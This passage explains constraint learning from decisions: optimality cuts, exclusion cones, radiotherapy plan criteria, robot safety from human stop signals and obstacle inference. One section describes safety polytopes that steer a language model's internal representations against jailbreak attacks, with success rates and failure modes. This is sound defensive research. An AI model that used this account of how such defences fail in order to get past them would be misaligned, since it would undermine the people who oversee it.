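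The program has infinitely many solutions, and the one it returns depends on a loss function chosen by the observer. With only one known objective, the choice can matter a great deal. In the running example, if that objective is to maximise x1 + x2, the imputed sets range from the unit square to all points with x1 + x2 ≤ 4.

### When the cost is not linear

Suppose the cost is a smooth convex function f(x), such as a sum of squares. If x0 is optimal, every feasible x satisfies f(x) ≥ f(x0). The points that satisfy this inequality form the level set, which is larger than it needs to be if the feasible set is convex.

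For example, suppose the decision-maker minimised x1² + x2² and chose (1,1), where the objective is 2. The level set is everything on or outside the circle of radius √2 around the origin. It includes (0,1.5), where the objective is 2.25. But if (0,1.5) were feasible, the point halfway between it and (1,1), which is (0.5,1.25), would be feasible too. The objective there is only about 1.81, so (1,1) would not have been optimal.

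The same argument works for any point. If x is feasible, then so is every point on the segment from x0 to x, and the cost cannot fall at the start of that segment. The rate at which it changes there is ∇f(x0)·(x − x0), where the gradient ∇f(x0) lists the slopes of f at x0 in each variable. So every feasible x satisfies

∇f(x0)·x ≥ ∇f(x0)·x0

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi call this the tangent half-space, because its boundary touches the level set at x0. In the example, it is x1 + x2 ≥ 2, which excludes (0,1.5). They prove that the tangent half-space contains every convex feasible set that makes x0 optimal. Adding it as a constraint to any convex set that fits the observations also makes x0 optimal, so it can replace the more complicated optimality conditions here too. For a linear cost, the tangent half-space is the ordinary cut.

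The tangent half-space depends on the feasible set being convex, but the ordinary cut does not. Without convexity, (0,1.5) could be feasible even if the points between it and (1,1) were not, and the level set would be the right bound.

An optimal decision can also give no cut. Suppose the decision-maker wanted to get as close as possible to (1.5,1.5) and chose that point. The gradient is zero there, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. The decision-maker reached the target without meeting any limit, so the observer learns nothing about where the limits are.

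Treating the wrong point as optimal can also exclude feasible decisions. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi use the best point in the convex hull of the accepted decisions, but with a curved cost this may be a point that nobody chose. Suppose the decision-maker in the running example wanted to be as close as possible to (1.5,3). The best point in the square is (1.5,2), and treating it as optimal gives the cut x2 ≤ 2, which excludes the feasible triangle above the square. The true optimum is (1.25,2.75). The observer could have noticed the problem, because the whole hull is feasible and an optimal decision would be at least as good as any point in it. If the best point in the hull is better than every recorded decision, none of those decisions was optimal.

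### Bounds on what a firm can produce

A firm that maximises profit gives cuts of the same kind. Suppose a steel plant sells steel at 1 per tonne. When energy costs 0.8 per unit, it uses 10 units to make 10 tonnes and earns a profit of 2. When energy costs 0.4, it uses 20 units to make 16 tonnes and earns 8. No feasible plan could have earned more at either set of prices, so every feasible plan satisfies

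steel ≤ 2 + 0.8 × energy

steel ≤ 8 + 0.4 × energy

With 15 units of energy, both inequalities limit output to 14 tonnes. If the production set is convex, the plant can make at least 13 tonnes, the average of the two observed plans. The observer therefore knows the maximum output at 15 units to within one tonne, although the plant has never used that amount.

Varian's inner bound also assumes free disposal, so with 25 units of energy the plant can make at least 16 tonnes. The cuts allow at most 18. Free disposal enlarges the inner bound but does not change the outer one. Because prices are positive, wasting inputs or output never raises profit, so any plan that satisfies the cuts still satisfies them if it is made more wasteful.

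Varian's theorems, as Lambert restates them, show that neither bound can be tightened. The inner bound is the smallest convex production set with free disposal that contains all the observed plans, and any set larger than the outer bound would include a plan more profitable than one the firm chose. In economics, the condition that every observed plan satisfies every cut is called the weak axiom of profit maximisation.

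Lambert used these bounds to judge the formulas that economists fit to production data. In his data on US agriculture, the bounds were fairly tight, and a sizeable share of the outputs predicted by the fitted formulas fell outside them.

With enough prices, the outer bound can match the true set exactly. The University of Wisconsin's lecture notes prove this for a firm whose profit is known at all possible prices, provided that its production set is convex, includes its boundary and has free disposal. *Prices, Profits, and Production* (Aguiar, Allen and Kashaev, 2018) shows that observing every ratio of prices is enough, since doubling all prices doubles the profit without changing the best plan. The observer can calculate the cuts from prices and profits alone, without knowing how much the firm produced.

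If the true set is not convex, no amount of price data will reveal its exact shape. A plan in a dent in the set's boundary is not the most profitable at any prices, so the firm would not choose it even if it were feasible. For the same reason, no linear cost can reveal a gap in the interior, like the pillar in the room described earlier.

### Decisions that are nearly optimal

People rarely find the exact optimum. If the observer knows that x0 cost at most ε more than the best feasible decision, every feasible x satisfies

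c·x ≥ c·x0 − ε

The boundary keeps its direction and moves outwards by ε divided by the length of c. If all three optimal decisions in the running example might miss the optimum by up to 0.1, the cuts become x1 + x2 ≤ 4.1, x1 ≥ 0.9 and x2 ≥ 0.9. The area of the outer set rises from 2 to 2.645. The inner set stays the same, so the area of the undecided region rises from 1 to 1.645.

If several decisions are known to be within ε of the same optimum, the worst of them gives the tightest cut. Suppose the decision-maker tried to minimise x1 twice, reaching 1 and 1.08, and both results are within 0.1 of the best possible. The first result implies only that x1 ≥ 0.9, but the second implies that x1 ≥ 0.98. If the second result had been 1.3, the margin of 0.1 would have been wrong, because 1.3 is 0.3 worse than the first result.

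We can therefore learn from the records that a margin is too small, but never that it is large enough. The observer who earlier mistook the best observed x2 for the maximum would have needed a margin of 1, and the five decisions contain no evidence of this.

The margin has to come from knowledge of the decision-maker. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argues that a departure from optimal behaviour should be judged by how much worse it made the objective and whether that amount matters economically. According to Lambert, Varian doubted there is a magic number but considered 5% reasonable. If a decision has an objective value of 100 and this is at most 5% above the minimum, the minimum is at least 100/1.05, or about 95.2. This value replaces c·x0 − ε in the cut.

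Ren and colleagues test a proposed feasible set using a related quantity, the cost of the observed decision minus the lowest cost in the set. If this difference is negative, the observed decision has a lower cost than anything in the set, so the set is too small. If it is positive, the set contains something with a lower cost than the observed decision. The set is too large if the difference exceeds the margin.

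With a curved cost, simply moving the tangent outwards is not safe. Take the decision (1,1) again, with cost x1² + x2², and suppose that it might be 0.01 above the minimum. Applying the same margin to the tangent would give x1 + x2 ≥ 1.995. But the true optimum could be slightly to one side of (1,1), and the correct tangent would then be tilted. For points at least 0.1 away from (1,1), the valid bound is

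x1 + x2 ≥ 2 − 0.1 × (distance from (1,1))

A feasible point at a distance of 5 could have a sum as low as 1.5, so a small uncertainty about the decision leads to much more uncertainty about points far from it.

### When there is no outer bound

An observer who does not know the cost can put almost no bound on the feasible set. A decision-maker who did not care about the outcome could have chosen any feasible point, so their choice gives no cut. If the set is convex, knowing that the cost was linear and nonzero helps a little. Suppose (2,2) was optimal for some such cost. Then (3,3) is infeasible, because otherwise (2,2) would lie in the interior of the feasible set, and some feasible point nearby would have a lower cost. The observer can exclude every point with both coordinates above 2 for the same reason, but no other points.

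Methods for this case produce a plausible feasible set instead of a bound on it. *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018) adjusts the constraint coefficients until a single observed solution is as close to optimal as possible for some nonzero cost. Chan and colleagues explain that the method starts from a prior estimate of the constraints and moves the nearest facet to the observed decision. The recovered set therefore depends on that estimate.

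Even when the costs are known, the outer set stays too large if they never vary in the right directions. Ren and colleagues give an example with two generators that must together supply exactly 1 unit of power. Each can produce up to 2, and their costs per unit are s and 1 − s. At s = 0.3, the operator uses only the first generator, and at s = 0.7 only the second. The point (0.3, 0.3) satisfies the cuts from both decisions, although it supplies only 0.6. Observing decisions at s = 0.49 and s = 0.51 would raise the lowest total allowed by the cuts to 0.98. But as long as both costs are positive, no cut can rule out supplying too much, so (2, 2) stays in the outer set.

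Known constraints that change from one decision to the next can make a cut from one day invalid on another. Suppose a budget limited x1 + x2 to 4 on the day the decision-maker chose (2,2), and the observer wants to know what will be feasible on a day with a larger budget. The cut x1 + x2 ≤ 4 was correct on the first day, but it may reflect only the budget. The observer can apply a cut to other days if the unknown set is convex and the chosen decision was strictly inside all the known limits on the day it was made. The decision-maker could then have taken a small step towards any better point without breaking a known limit, so only the unknown constraints can have stopped them.

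If the unknown constraints change too, a cut may apply only to the decision it came from. The observer can still pool some of the evidence if the feasible set only grows, as it might with technical progress. A decision from an earlier year then belongs in the inner set of every later year, and a cut from a later year holds for every earlier one, but the reverse need not be true in either case.

Aguiar and colleagues similarly assume that a more productive firm can do everything a less productive one can. At any prices, the more productive firm then earns at least as much profit. If prices are also unrelated to productivity, a firm in the middle of the productivity ranking will be in the middle of the profit ranking at any prices. The observer can therefore combine cuts from different firms with the same rank.

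Finally, the decision-maker may have goals unknown to the observer. A treatment planner minimising the dose to the heart may also avoid plans that take a long time to deliver. If a slow plan with a lower dose was available, the cut wrongly excludes it. No margin is guaranteed to prevent this unless the observer can bound the hidden goal's effect. If the goal changes the cost of any plan by at most δ, the chosen plan is within 2δ of the optimum for the known cost, so the observer can use 2δ as the margin.

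## Adding examples known to be infeasible

An observer can use a rejected decision without knowing the decision-maker's objective, which an optimality cut requires. They only need to know that the decision violated the constraints. If the feasible set is convex, the rejection also rules out a region beyond that decision.

### The exclusion cone

Let H be the convex hull of the accepted decisions and z a rejected decision outside it. Suppose another point x were feasible. Every weighted average of x and the accepted decisions would then be feasible too. If z is one of those averages, this is a contradiction, so x must be infeasible. The condition is

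z = tx + (1 − t)h, with h in H and 0 < t ≤ 1

Solving for x gives

x = z + s(z − h), where s = (1 − t)/t ≥ 0

So if the observer draws a line from any point of the hull through z, every point on the line beyond z is infeasible. The infeasible parts of all such lines form a cone with its tip at z, pointing away from the hull.

The rejection rules out only points in the cone. If x is outside the cone, the convex hull of x and the accepted decisions does not contain z, so x is consistent with the data as long as it satisfies the known constraints and the optimality cuts. If there are several rejections, the observer removes one cone from the outer set for each rejection.

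To test a point x, the observer can reuse the membership program from the inner set. They add x to the accepted decisions and check whether each rejected decision z is in the enlarged hull. This takes one small linear program per rejected decision and doesn't require computing the cone's facets. If any z is in the hull even without x, the labels contradict each other and the observer needs a method for noisy data.

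In the running example, suppose the decision-maker rejects (2.4,1.2). This point satisfies all three optimality cuts, so the observer had not ruled it out. The edges of its cone extend the lines from (2,1) and (2,2) beyond the rejected point. The first edge meets x1 + x2 = 4 at (8/3,4/3), and the second meets x2 = 1 at (2.5,1). Inside the outer triangle, the cone covers a region with corners (2.4,1.2), (8/3,4/3), (3,1) and (2.5,1). Removing this region, which has an area of 7/60, or about 0.117, reduces the area of the outer set from 2 to 1.883. The infeasible part of the triangle had an area of 0.32, so the rejection removes just over a third of it.

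A rejection close to the boundary is much more useful than one far beyond it:

| Rejected decision | Excess over the true limit on x1 | Area ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| (2.25,1.5) | 0.05 | 0.208 |
| (2.4,1.2) | 0.2 | 0.117 |
| (2.8,1.1) | 0.6 | 0.011 |

New accepted decisions widen the cones of earlier rejections. If the decision-maker later accepts (2.2,1) and (2.2,1.8), the area that the rejected decision (2.4,1.2) rules out rises from 0.117 to 0.133. The observer should therefore keep every rejected example and recompute the cones when the hull grows.

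In d dimensions, the cone has no volume unless there are at least d accepted decisions, because each one adds at most one new direction. If treatment plans are described by 14 measures, one rejected plan and ten accepted plans rule out a region of at most ten dimensions, which has no volume in the full space.

### Why there is no largest consistent set

Before the rejection, the outer triangle was the largest consistent set. Now there is no largest consistent set, because the outer set is no longer convex. For example, it includes (2.3,1.1) and (2.5,1.3) but not their midpoint, (2.4,1.2).

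Any convex set that omits (2.4,1.2) lies on one side of some line through that point. A consistent set that cannot grow any further is therefore the triangle cut by such a line, with the whole square on the side that remains. The line can turn through 90 degrees without cutting into the square, so there are infinitely many of these maximal sets. Three of them are:

| Boundary through (2.4,1.2) | Area of the set | Upper limit on x1 | Feasible area left out |
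|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = x1/2 | 1.833 | 8/3 | 0.01 |
| x1 = 2.4 | 1.82 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 2x1 + x2 = 6 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 0.02 |

Two of the three maximal sets leave out part of the true feasible set, and the observer cannot tell which two. A method that returns a single maximal set therefore does not give an outer bound, even if that set fits all the data.

To bound a new objective, the observer must consider all the maximal sets. Here the first and last are enough, because every point outside the cone is on the square's side of at least one of the cone's edges. From these two sets, the observer can conclude that x1 must be below 8/3, whereas the cuts alone allowed 3. But the work can double with each further rejection, since the observer may have to try every combination of edges. In the plane, 20 rejections could require about a million linear programs.

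### What a narrower class adds

If the observer knows what each constraint measures, they can sometimes tell which limit a rejected decision violated. Suppose they know, as before, that x1 has upper and lower limits, x2 has a lower limit and x1 + x2 has an upper limit. The accepted decisions show that the rejected decision (2.4,1.2) is within three of these limits. Its total of 3.6, for example, is below the 4 reached by (2,2). The rejected decision must therefore exceed the upper limit on x1, so every point with x1 of 2.4 or more is infeasible. This removes an area of 0.18 from the triangle instead of 0.117. The same reasoning would not work for (2.5,2), which is beyond the observed range of both x1 and the sum.

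A rejection never enlarges the inner set if the observer assumes only convexity, but it can if they also know how many constraints are missing. Suppose the three sides of the triangle are known constraints and exactly one linear constraint is unknown. The points that violate a linear constraint form a half-space, so if (1,3) violated the same constraint as the rejected point (2.4,1.2), every point between them would violate it too. But the segment between them passes through the square, where every point is feasible. So (1,3) must be feasible, and so must the triangle above the square, which raises the certified area from 1 to 1.5.

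### Fitting constraints to both kinds of decision

Many applications need one list of constraints, such as a set of criteria for treatment planners. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi find one with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every accepted decision has to satisfy all the constraints, and every rejected decision has to violate at least one. For linear constraints ai·x ≥ bi, these conditions can be written as

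ai·pk ≥ bi for every constraint i and accepted decision k

ai·zj ≤ bi − ε + M(1 − yij) for every constraint i and rejected decision j

y1j + … + ymj ≥ 1 for every rejected decision j

Here m is the number of constraints, ε is a small positive margin and M is a large number. Each yij is 0 or 1. If yij is 1, the second line forces decision zj to violate constraint i by at least ε. If yij is 0, M makes the right-hand side so large that the line has no effect. The third line ensures that each rejected decision violates at least one constraint.

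The observer has to choose M carefully. If it is too small, the second line restricts the constraints even when yij is 0. If it is too large, rounding can make a rejected decision count as violating a constraint that it satisfies. For example, solvers often accept 0.99999 as equal to 1, which leaves a slack of 1 when M = 100,000.

The observer also has to choose m, the number of constraints. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi show that m never needs to exceed the number of rejected decisions plus one. Each rejected decision lies outside the convex hull of the accepted ones, so one half-space can exclude it. The additional constraint is the tangent half-space from the previous section, which makes the best accepted decision optimal.

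In their reduced formulation, the tangent half-space replaces the optimality conditions, as before. The remaining problem is to separate the accepted decisions from the rejected ones. If a rejected decision already violates the tangent half-space or a known constraint, the observer can leave it out.

The binary variables are still a problem because, with three constraints and 20 rejected decisions, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to choose one violated constraint for each decision. An observer who allows a separate constraint for every rejected decision avoids this search, because they can find each constraint on its own. But the list of constraints may be long, and many of them may be based on only one rejected decision.

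Many sets of constraints usually satisfy these conditions, so the program also needs an objective. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi use one that favours a wide separation between accepted and rejected decisions. In the running example, the line that leaves the widest gap between the square and (2.4,1.2) is x1 = 2.2, which happens to be the true limit. If the rejected decision had been (2.8,1.2), the same rule would have given x1 = 2.4, and the fitted set would have included infeasible points. Maximising the gap is a sensible way to choose between consistent sets, but it does not show which points inside the gap are feasible.

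### The radiotherapy study

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi tested their method on the breast cancer plans mentioned earlier. They expanded five original plans to 105 by perturbing them, and inferred ten constraints. They split the plans 60/40 between fitting and testing. In the March 2024 version of the paper, 98.4% of the plans inside the inferred set were accepted, and the set contained 94.2% of all accepted plans.

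The inferred set is therefore neither an inner set, because it includes some rejected plans, nor an outer set, because it leaves out about 6% of the accepted ones. It is closer to a classifier that rarely labels a bad plan acceptable. A planner could use it to screen drafts before sending them to the oncologist.

The study's design makes these results look stronger than they are. Perturbed copies of the same plan can be in both the training and test sets, so the method may be tested on plans almost identical to ones it has already seen. If each original has about 21 versions, the chance that a random split puts all the versions of a given plan in the test set is less than one in 100 million. The results show how well the method recognises variations on familiar plans, but a hospital needs to know how well it would work for a new patient.

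A better test would hold out one original plan and all its copies, and repeat this for each of the five original plans. Even if all five tests succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Four of the five original plans were accepted, so the data contain only one original rejected plan. Any other rejected plans are perturbed copies. The five original plans can differ in at most four independent directions out of 14. All the variation in the remaining directions comes from the perturbations, so the inferred limits depend on how the researchers generated those perturbations.

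### Safety polytopes for language models

A mixed-integer program is impractical with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Chen and colleagues, whose safety polytope for language models was described earlier, keep the same requirements but replace the exact search with gradient descent. Their loss function penalises a safe example for every facet it crosses or comes too close to. For each unsafe example, a heuristic chooses one facet, and the loss function penalises the example only if it fails to cross that facet by a sufficient margin.

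They also use the polytope to change what the model writes. Before each new word, the method checks whether the model's internal representation is inside the polytope. If the representation is outside, the method looks for a small change that would move it inside. In tests of nine attack methods on three small models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. However, the method sometimes produced incoherent text under attack, especially with Ministral-8B, so a failed attack did not always mean a sensible refusal.

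An ordinary neural network classified the examples for Llama2-7B more accurately than the polytope (97% compared with 91%), but it was a worse defence when used to steer the model in the same way. Steering moves representations to places where there may be no labelled examples, so accuracy on existing examples is a poor guide to how well steering will work.

The defence stopped improving at around 20 to 30 facets, and unsafe examples rarely crossed many of them. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, instead fitted separate constraints for each of 14 categories of harm. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes each representation using a few active features. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, their procedure chose two constraints for each of 12 categories, with accuracies between about 95% and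 99%.

This does not show that two is the natural number of constraints, because two is the smallest number the procedure could return. It sets the number by clustering the unsafe examples and comparing a score that is undefined for a single cluster. Uehara and colleagues tested only classification, not resistance to attacks.

They tried cones as well as flat constraints. An example counts as unsafe if it falls inside any of the cones, so the safe region need not be convex. These cones have the same kind of shape as the exclusion cone, but training fits their position and width to the labels, so falling inside one suggests that an example is unsafe but doesn't prove it.

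### Labels on whole trajectories

A label on a whole trajectory does not show which state was unsafe. The same problem arises with unobserved trajectories that the observer infers to be unsafe because they would have had a lower objective value than a demonstration. The mixed-integer model then needs a binary variable for every combination of state and constraint, and at least one of these variables must be 1 for each rejected trajectory.

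Such a label also rules out less. A point x can be ruled out only if accepting it would make every state in the trajectory safe, so the trajectory rules out only the overlap of its states' cones. Suppose a robot in the running example moves through (2,1.2), (2.3,1.2) and (2.6,1.2), and an observer learns that the trajectory was unsafe. The first state is in the inner set, so at least one of the other two is unsafe. The overlap of their cones is the cone of (2.6,1.2), which covers only 0.05 of the triangle. If the observer knew that (2.3,1.2) was unsafe, they could rule out 0.163 of it.

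A person watching the robot can provide this information by stopping it as soon as it becomes unsafe. The stop identifies one unsafe state and shows that the earlier states were acceptable. But people often stop a robot early because a collision seems imminent, so the label depends on how cautious the person is as well as where the obstacles are.

### Unsafe regions from human stop signals

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use stop signals without assuming that the safe set is convex or has any other particular shape. They build a region that is likely to contain the next state at which the person would stop the robot. The simplest version works as follows:

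1. Record the N states at which the person stopped the robot.
2. For each one, measure the distance to the nearest other stopped state.
3. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as the radius r, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the accepted miss rate.
4. Flag every state within r of any stopped state.

Suppose a robot moves along a line where everything above 2.2 is unsafe, and a person stops it at 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.9. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For a miss rate of 20%, k is 5 × 0.8 = 4, so r is 0.3 and the method flags everything from 2.0 to 3.2. This includes the safe positions between 2.0 and 2.2, where the method will raise false alarms.

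The method relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique based on ranks. If the next stopped state comes from the same distribution as the others, its nearest-neighbour distance is equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1, provided the new state also counts as a possible neighbour of the old ones. The method leaves it out when computing the old distances, which can only make those distances, and therefore r, larger. The region therefore still contains the new state with probability at least 1 − ε.

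This probability is an average over possible sets of training data, so the region from one set may do better or worse. The method also cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(N + 1), which is about 3.8% for 25 stops.

To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also use states from safe runs. They subtract the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest stopped state, and flag a state if the result is low enough. The guarantee still holds, because the calibration works for any measure of dissimilarity. With squared distances, the flagged region is a union of polyhedra, which a controller can treat as obstacles.

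The guarantee also covers whole runs. The system misses a run that becomes unsafe only if it gives no warning at any state, including the one where the person would have stopped the robot. The chance of this is at most ε. If a share β of all runs become unsafe, then at most a share εβ of all runs become unsafe without warning.

A flagged state may be safe, whereas every point in the exclusion cone is infeasible if the assumptions hold. Flagging can also miss unsafe states, especially ones the robot never went near during training.

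In one simulation, a quadcopter flew towards a goal with no information about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of training runs. With 25 crashes as training data and ε set to 0.2, ending a flight when the system gave a warning prevented every collision in 50 test flights. In a larger test with 20 training sets, the share of flights that crashed without warning stayed within the εβ bound. The method separated safe and unsafe flights about as well as a random forest that gave equal weight to both classes, and better than the other classifiers tested.

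The method also worked with camera images. An annotator watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. With the images compressed to 400 numbers, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen ε.

Avoiding the flagged region was harder than warning about it. When Feldman and colleagues constrained the quadcopter's path to avoid the region, with ε set to 0.1, it still crashed in 32% of flights. The guarantee applies to the original controller's errors, and the constraint changed where errors happened. Crashes were now concentrated at obstacle corners outside the region. The same can happen with any estimated set, because an optimiser tends to push decisions towards the set's boundary, where mistakes in the estimate matter most.

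They had more success when they left the original controller in charge until its planned path entered the flagged region, then steered towards a recorded safe flight. This cut the crash rate to 14% in a batch of 50 flights. If every crash came from a missed warning, the rate would have been about 5%. Results across repeated experiments were close to estimates made this way, but the estimates are not guaranteed to hold, since the quadcopter can also crash after a warning.

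For a test on a real quadcopter, one of the authors watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for example because the quadcopter passed too close to a table or flew through a ladder. The researchers then made 30 real flights with the new controller, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. Compared with simulated flights of the original controller, the quadcopter flew higher above the table and avoided going through the ladder, although its danger score occasionally crossed the warning threshold. Because the original controller's flights were simulated, the test does not show how much safer the new controller was in the real room.

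The guarantee weakens if conditions change after training. Feldman and colleagues measure the change by the total variation distance D between the old and new distributions of unsafe states, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Their proof shows that the probability of flagging the next unsafe state is still at least

1 − ε − (N/(N + 1))(2D − D²)

With 25 stops, ε = 0.05 and D = 0.1, the guaranteed rate falls from 95% to about 77%. In a simulation, the miss rate stayed near 5% when the training data included crashes in both halves of the room, even if the balance between them later changed. It rose sharply when all the training flights started in one half and the quadcopter was then used in the other.

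People may also disagree about what is unsafe. Before pooling two people's stops, the observer can build a region for each person and check whether it contains about 1 − ε of the other's stops. If it does not, Feldman and colleagues recommend keeping the regions separate and flagging any state that falls in either one. This preserves the guarantee for both people but produces more false alarms for each.

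## Recovering safe and unsafe regions from trajectories

If a demonstrator wants the shortest path but takes a longer one, something must have blocked every shorter path. In 2018, Chou and colleagues used this observation to develop a method for mapping unknown obstacles. The observer needs no rejected examples, because they can infer which trajectories must be unsafe.

### Inferring unsafe trajectories

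In the forward problem, a robot minimises the cost of a trajectory subject to constraints. The observer knows the start, the goal, the robot's dynamics (the rule for how each action changes its state) and the limits on its actions, but not the unsafe set that every state must stay out of. As with the optimality cut, any trajectory that satisfies the known constraints and has a lower cost than an optimal demonstration must be infeasible, so it must enter the unsafe set.

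Suppose the running example again describes positions in a room, with a pillar where x1 is between 1.6 and 1.8 and x2 is between 1.1 and 1.3. A robot has to get from (1.5,1.2) to (1.9,1.2) in two steps of at most 0.25 each, by the shortest path. Only the positions where its steps end have to be safe, and the edge of the pillar counts as safe. The robot goes through (1.7,1.3), so its path is 0.447 long, compared with 0.4 for a straight line.

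An observer who knows all this except the pillar can conclude that a middle position is unsafe if it is within 0.25 of both ends and would have made the path shorter than 0.447. These positions cover an area of 0.017, about 43% of the pillar. They include (1.7,1.2), which the convex hull wrongly certified as feasible.

Here only one position can vary, so the observer can describe exactly which trajectories have a lower objective value than the demonstration. Longer trajectories have too many variables for this, so Chou and colleagues sample the trajectories with lower values, using a method called hit-and-run. The observer starts with any such trajectory and picks a random direction in which to change it. They work out how far they can go before the objective value becomes too high or the trajectory breaks a known constraint, and move a random distance within that range. After enough repetitions,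 the samples are spread evenly over the set of trajectories with lower values.

Finding the range is the difficult part. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the observer only has to solve a quadratic equation, but a general convex cost requires a numerical search. If the set of lower-cost trajectories is not convex, the line may leave the set and re-enter it, so the algorithm tries random distances, shrinking the range after each failure, until one lands in the set. Covering the set then takes more samples. If the algorithm misses some lower-cost trajectories, the certified unsafe region is smaller but still correct.

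### Combining the evidence on a grid

The observer next divides the space into cells. Each cell i has a variable Oi, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The possible unsafe sets are the solutions of an integer program with two kinds of condition:

sum of Oi over the cells visited = 0, for every demonstration

sum of Oi over the cells visited ≥ 1, for every inferred unsafe trajectory

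A single solution is only a guess. To find the cells that are unsafe in every solution, the observer sets each unvisited cell to safe in turn and uses the solver to check whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is certainly unsafe. The tests are independent, so the observer can run them in parallel.

If the observer assumes nothing about the shape of the unsafe set, marking more unvisited cells as unsafe never breaks either condition. To test whether an unvisited cell must be unsafe, the observer can therefore mark all the other unvisited cells as unsafe. A solution then fails to exist only if some inferred unsafe trajectory passes through the tested cell and otherwise stays in cells that the demonstrations visited. Because any unvisited cell can be marked unsafe, the observer can never certify one as safe. The solver becomes useful when an extra assumption links the cells, for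 example that the unsafe set is connected.

Chou and colleagues also tried picking the smoothest solution, in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same label. In one experiment, this solution matched a U-shaped obstacle exactly, but smoothness doesn't guarantee that a solution is correct.

### Finding the unsafe state

An inferred unsafe trajectory is as ambiguous as a rejected one. Suppose it passes through ten cells, and the observer knows that the first and last are safe. The other eight can be labeled safe or unsafe in 2^8 = 256 ways, and knowing that the trajectory is unsafe rules out only the labeling in which all eight are safe.

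The observer can learn much more by changing only a short part of a demonstration. If moving a single state improves the trajectory's objective value, the new state must be unsafe, because all the others are known from the demonstration to be safe. This rules out every set in which that state's cell is safe, which can be half of the remaining possibilities. For the same reason, every path with a better objective value in the pillar example identified an unsafe position.

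For costs that add up over time, such as path length or energy, lowering the cost of one segment lowers the cost of the whole trajectory. The observer can therefore sample short segments separately. But the dynamics may not allow very short changes. A car cannot move sideways for one moment without changing its path before and after, so the observer has to vary several states together and is again unsure which one is unsafe.

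The five-by-five grid described earlier shows how much the inferred trajectories add. It is small enough for the observer to list all lower-cost paths instead of sampling them.

| Demonstrations | Unvisited cells | Possible unsafe sets, using demonstrations only | Possible unsafe sets, using inferred unsafe trajectories too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 48 |
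| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 3 |

After two demonstrations, the inferred trajectories leave 3 in 256 of the possible sets. The trajectories inferred from the third and fourth demonstrations rule out no more sets, so those demonstrations help only by visiting four more safe cells.

### How much of the unsafe set is learnable

To certify a state as unsafe without assuming a shape for the unsafe set, the observer needs an unsafe trajectory on which every other state is known to be safe. The unsafe state is then one step from a safe one, so if no step is longer than Δx, it must lie within Δx of the unsafe set's boundary. The observer can therefore certify only a shell of thickness Δx inside that boundary, however many demonstrations there are.

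For a square obstacle 10 units wide, the shell covers 36% of the area if steps can be up to 1 unit long, but only 4% if they can be up to 0.1 units long. In continuous time, the step length shrinks to zero and the shell shrinks to the obstacle's boundary.

A robot can still plan safely without knowing what is inside the shell. Chou and colleagues (2019) prove that a robot starting from a safe state cannot reach the interior without first landing in the shell, so if the observer has certified the whole shell, the robot only needs to avoid the shell to stay out of the interior.

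Demonstrations rarely reveal the whole shell, though. With the U-shaped obstacle, the observer could not certify the states next to its long straight edges, because no shorter path has only one state there. If the safe set is convex and the robot minimises path length, the observer learns nothing about the set's limits, because the straight line between any two safe positions is also safe. In the running example without the pillar, the robot would never need a detour, so its paths would not reveal the limits on x1 and x2. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* addresses this kind of problem by choosing starts and goals that force the demonstrator to pass close to the unsafe set.

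 The 2025 paper places them as close to the estimated unsafe set as it can while keeping them probably safe.

### When the certified unsafe region is correct

For a discrete-time system, Chou and colleagues first proved that every certified unsafe state is truly unsafe if the unsafe set is at least Δx thick, meaning that one can move up to Δx straight inwards from any point on its boundary without leaving the set. This thickness is sufficient but not necessary, and their 2019 proof requires only that the true unsafe set be one of the solutions, the same condition as for the inner and outer sets.

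On a grid, the true set is a solution only if every cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Suppose a cell straddles the edge of the pillar and a demonstration crosses its safe part. The program then marks the whole cell as safe. If a trajectory with a lower objective value enters the unsafe part, the program has to mark another cell on that trajectory as unsafe, even though that other cell may be safe.

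Continuous motion can cause the same error because the observer records positions only at intervals. If a trajectory hits an obstacle between two recorded positions, the program marks one of those positions as unsafe instead. To prevent this, the observer must record at least one position in every cell that the trajectory crosses.

If the cells line up with the obstacle but positions are recorded too infrequently, the certified states can lie outside the unsafe set by at most the robot's top speed times the duration of the longest sampled segment. This bound can be very loose. In an experiment with a simulated car moving at a speed of 1, the longest trajectory lasted 14.1 seconds, so the bound allowed errors of at least 14 units. Chou and colleagues found much smaller actual errors, and recording positions more often is usually easy.

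The cells can describe something other than position. In one test, a robot crossed hilly terrain and would slip if the slope reached 0.05. The observer divided the possible slopes into intervals of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. But a grid becomes too large if the constraint depends on many variables. With 20 intervals per variable, six variables give 64 million cells.

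### Replacing cells with parameters

The 2019 method avoids the grid by assuming a shape for the unsafe set and describing it with a list of parameters, θ. For a box, θ gives the positions of its sides. A value of θ is consistent if every demonstrated state is outside the unsafe set A(θ) and every inferred unsafe trajectory has at least one state inside it. If F is the set of all consistent values, then

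guaranteed unsafe set = the states inside A(θ) for every θ in F

guaranteed safe set = the states outside A(θ) for every θ in F

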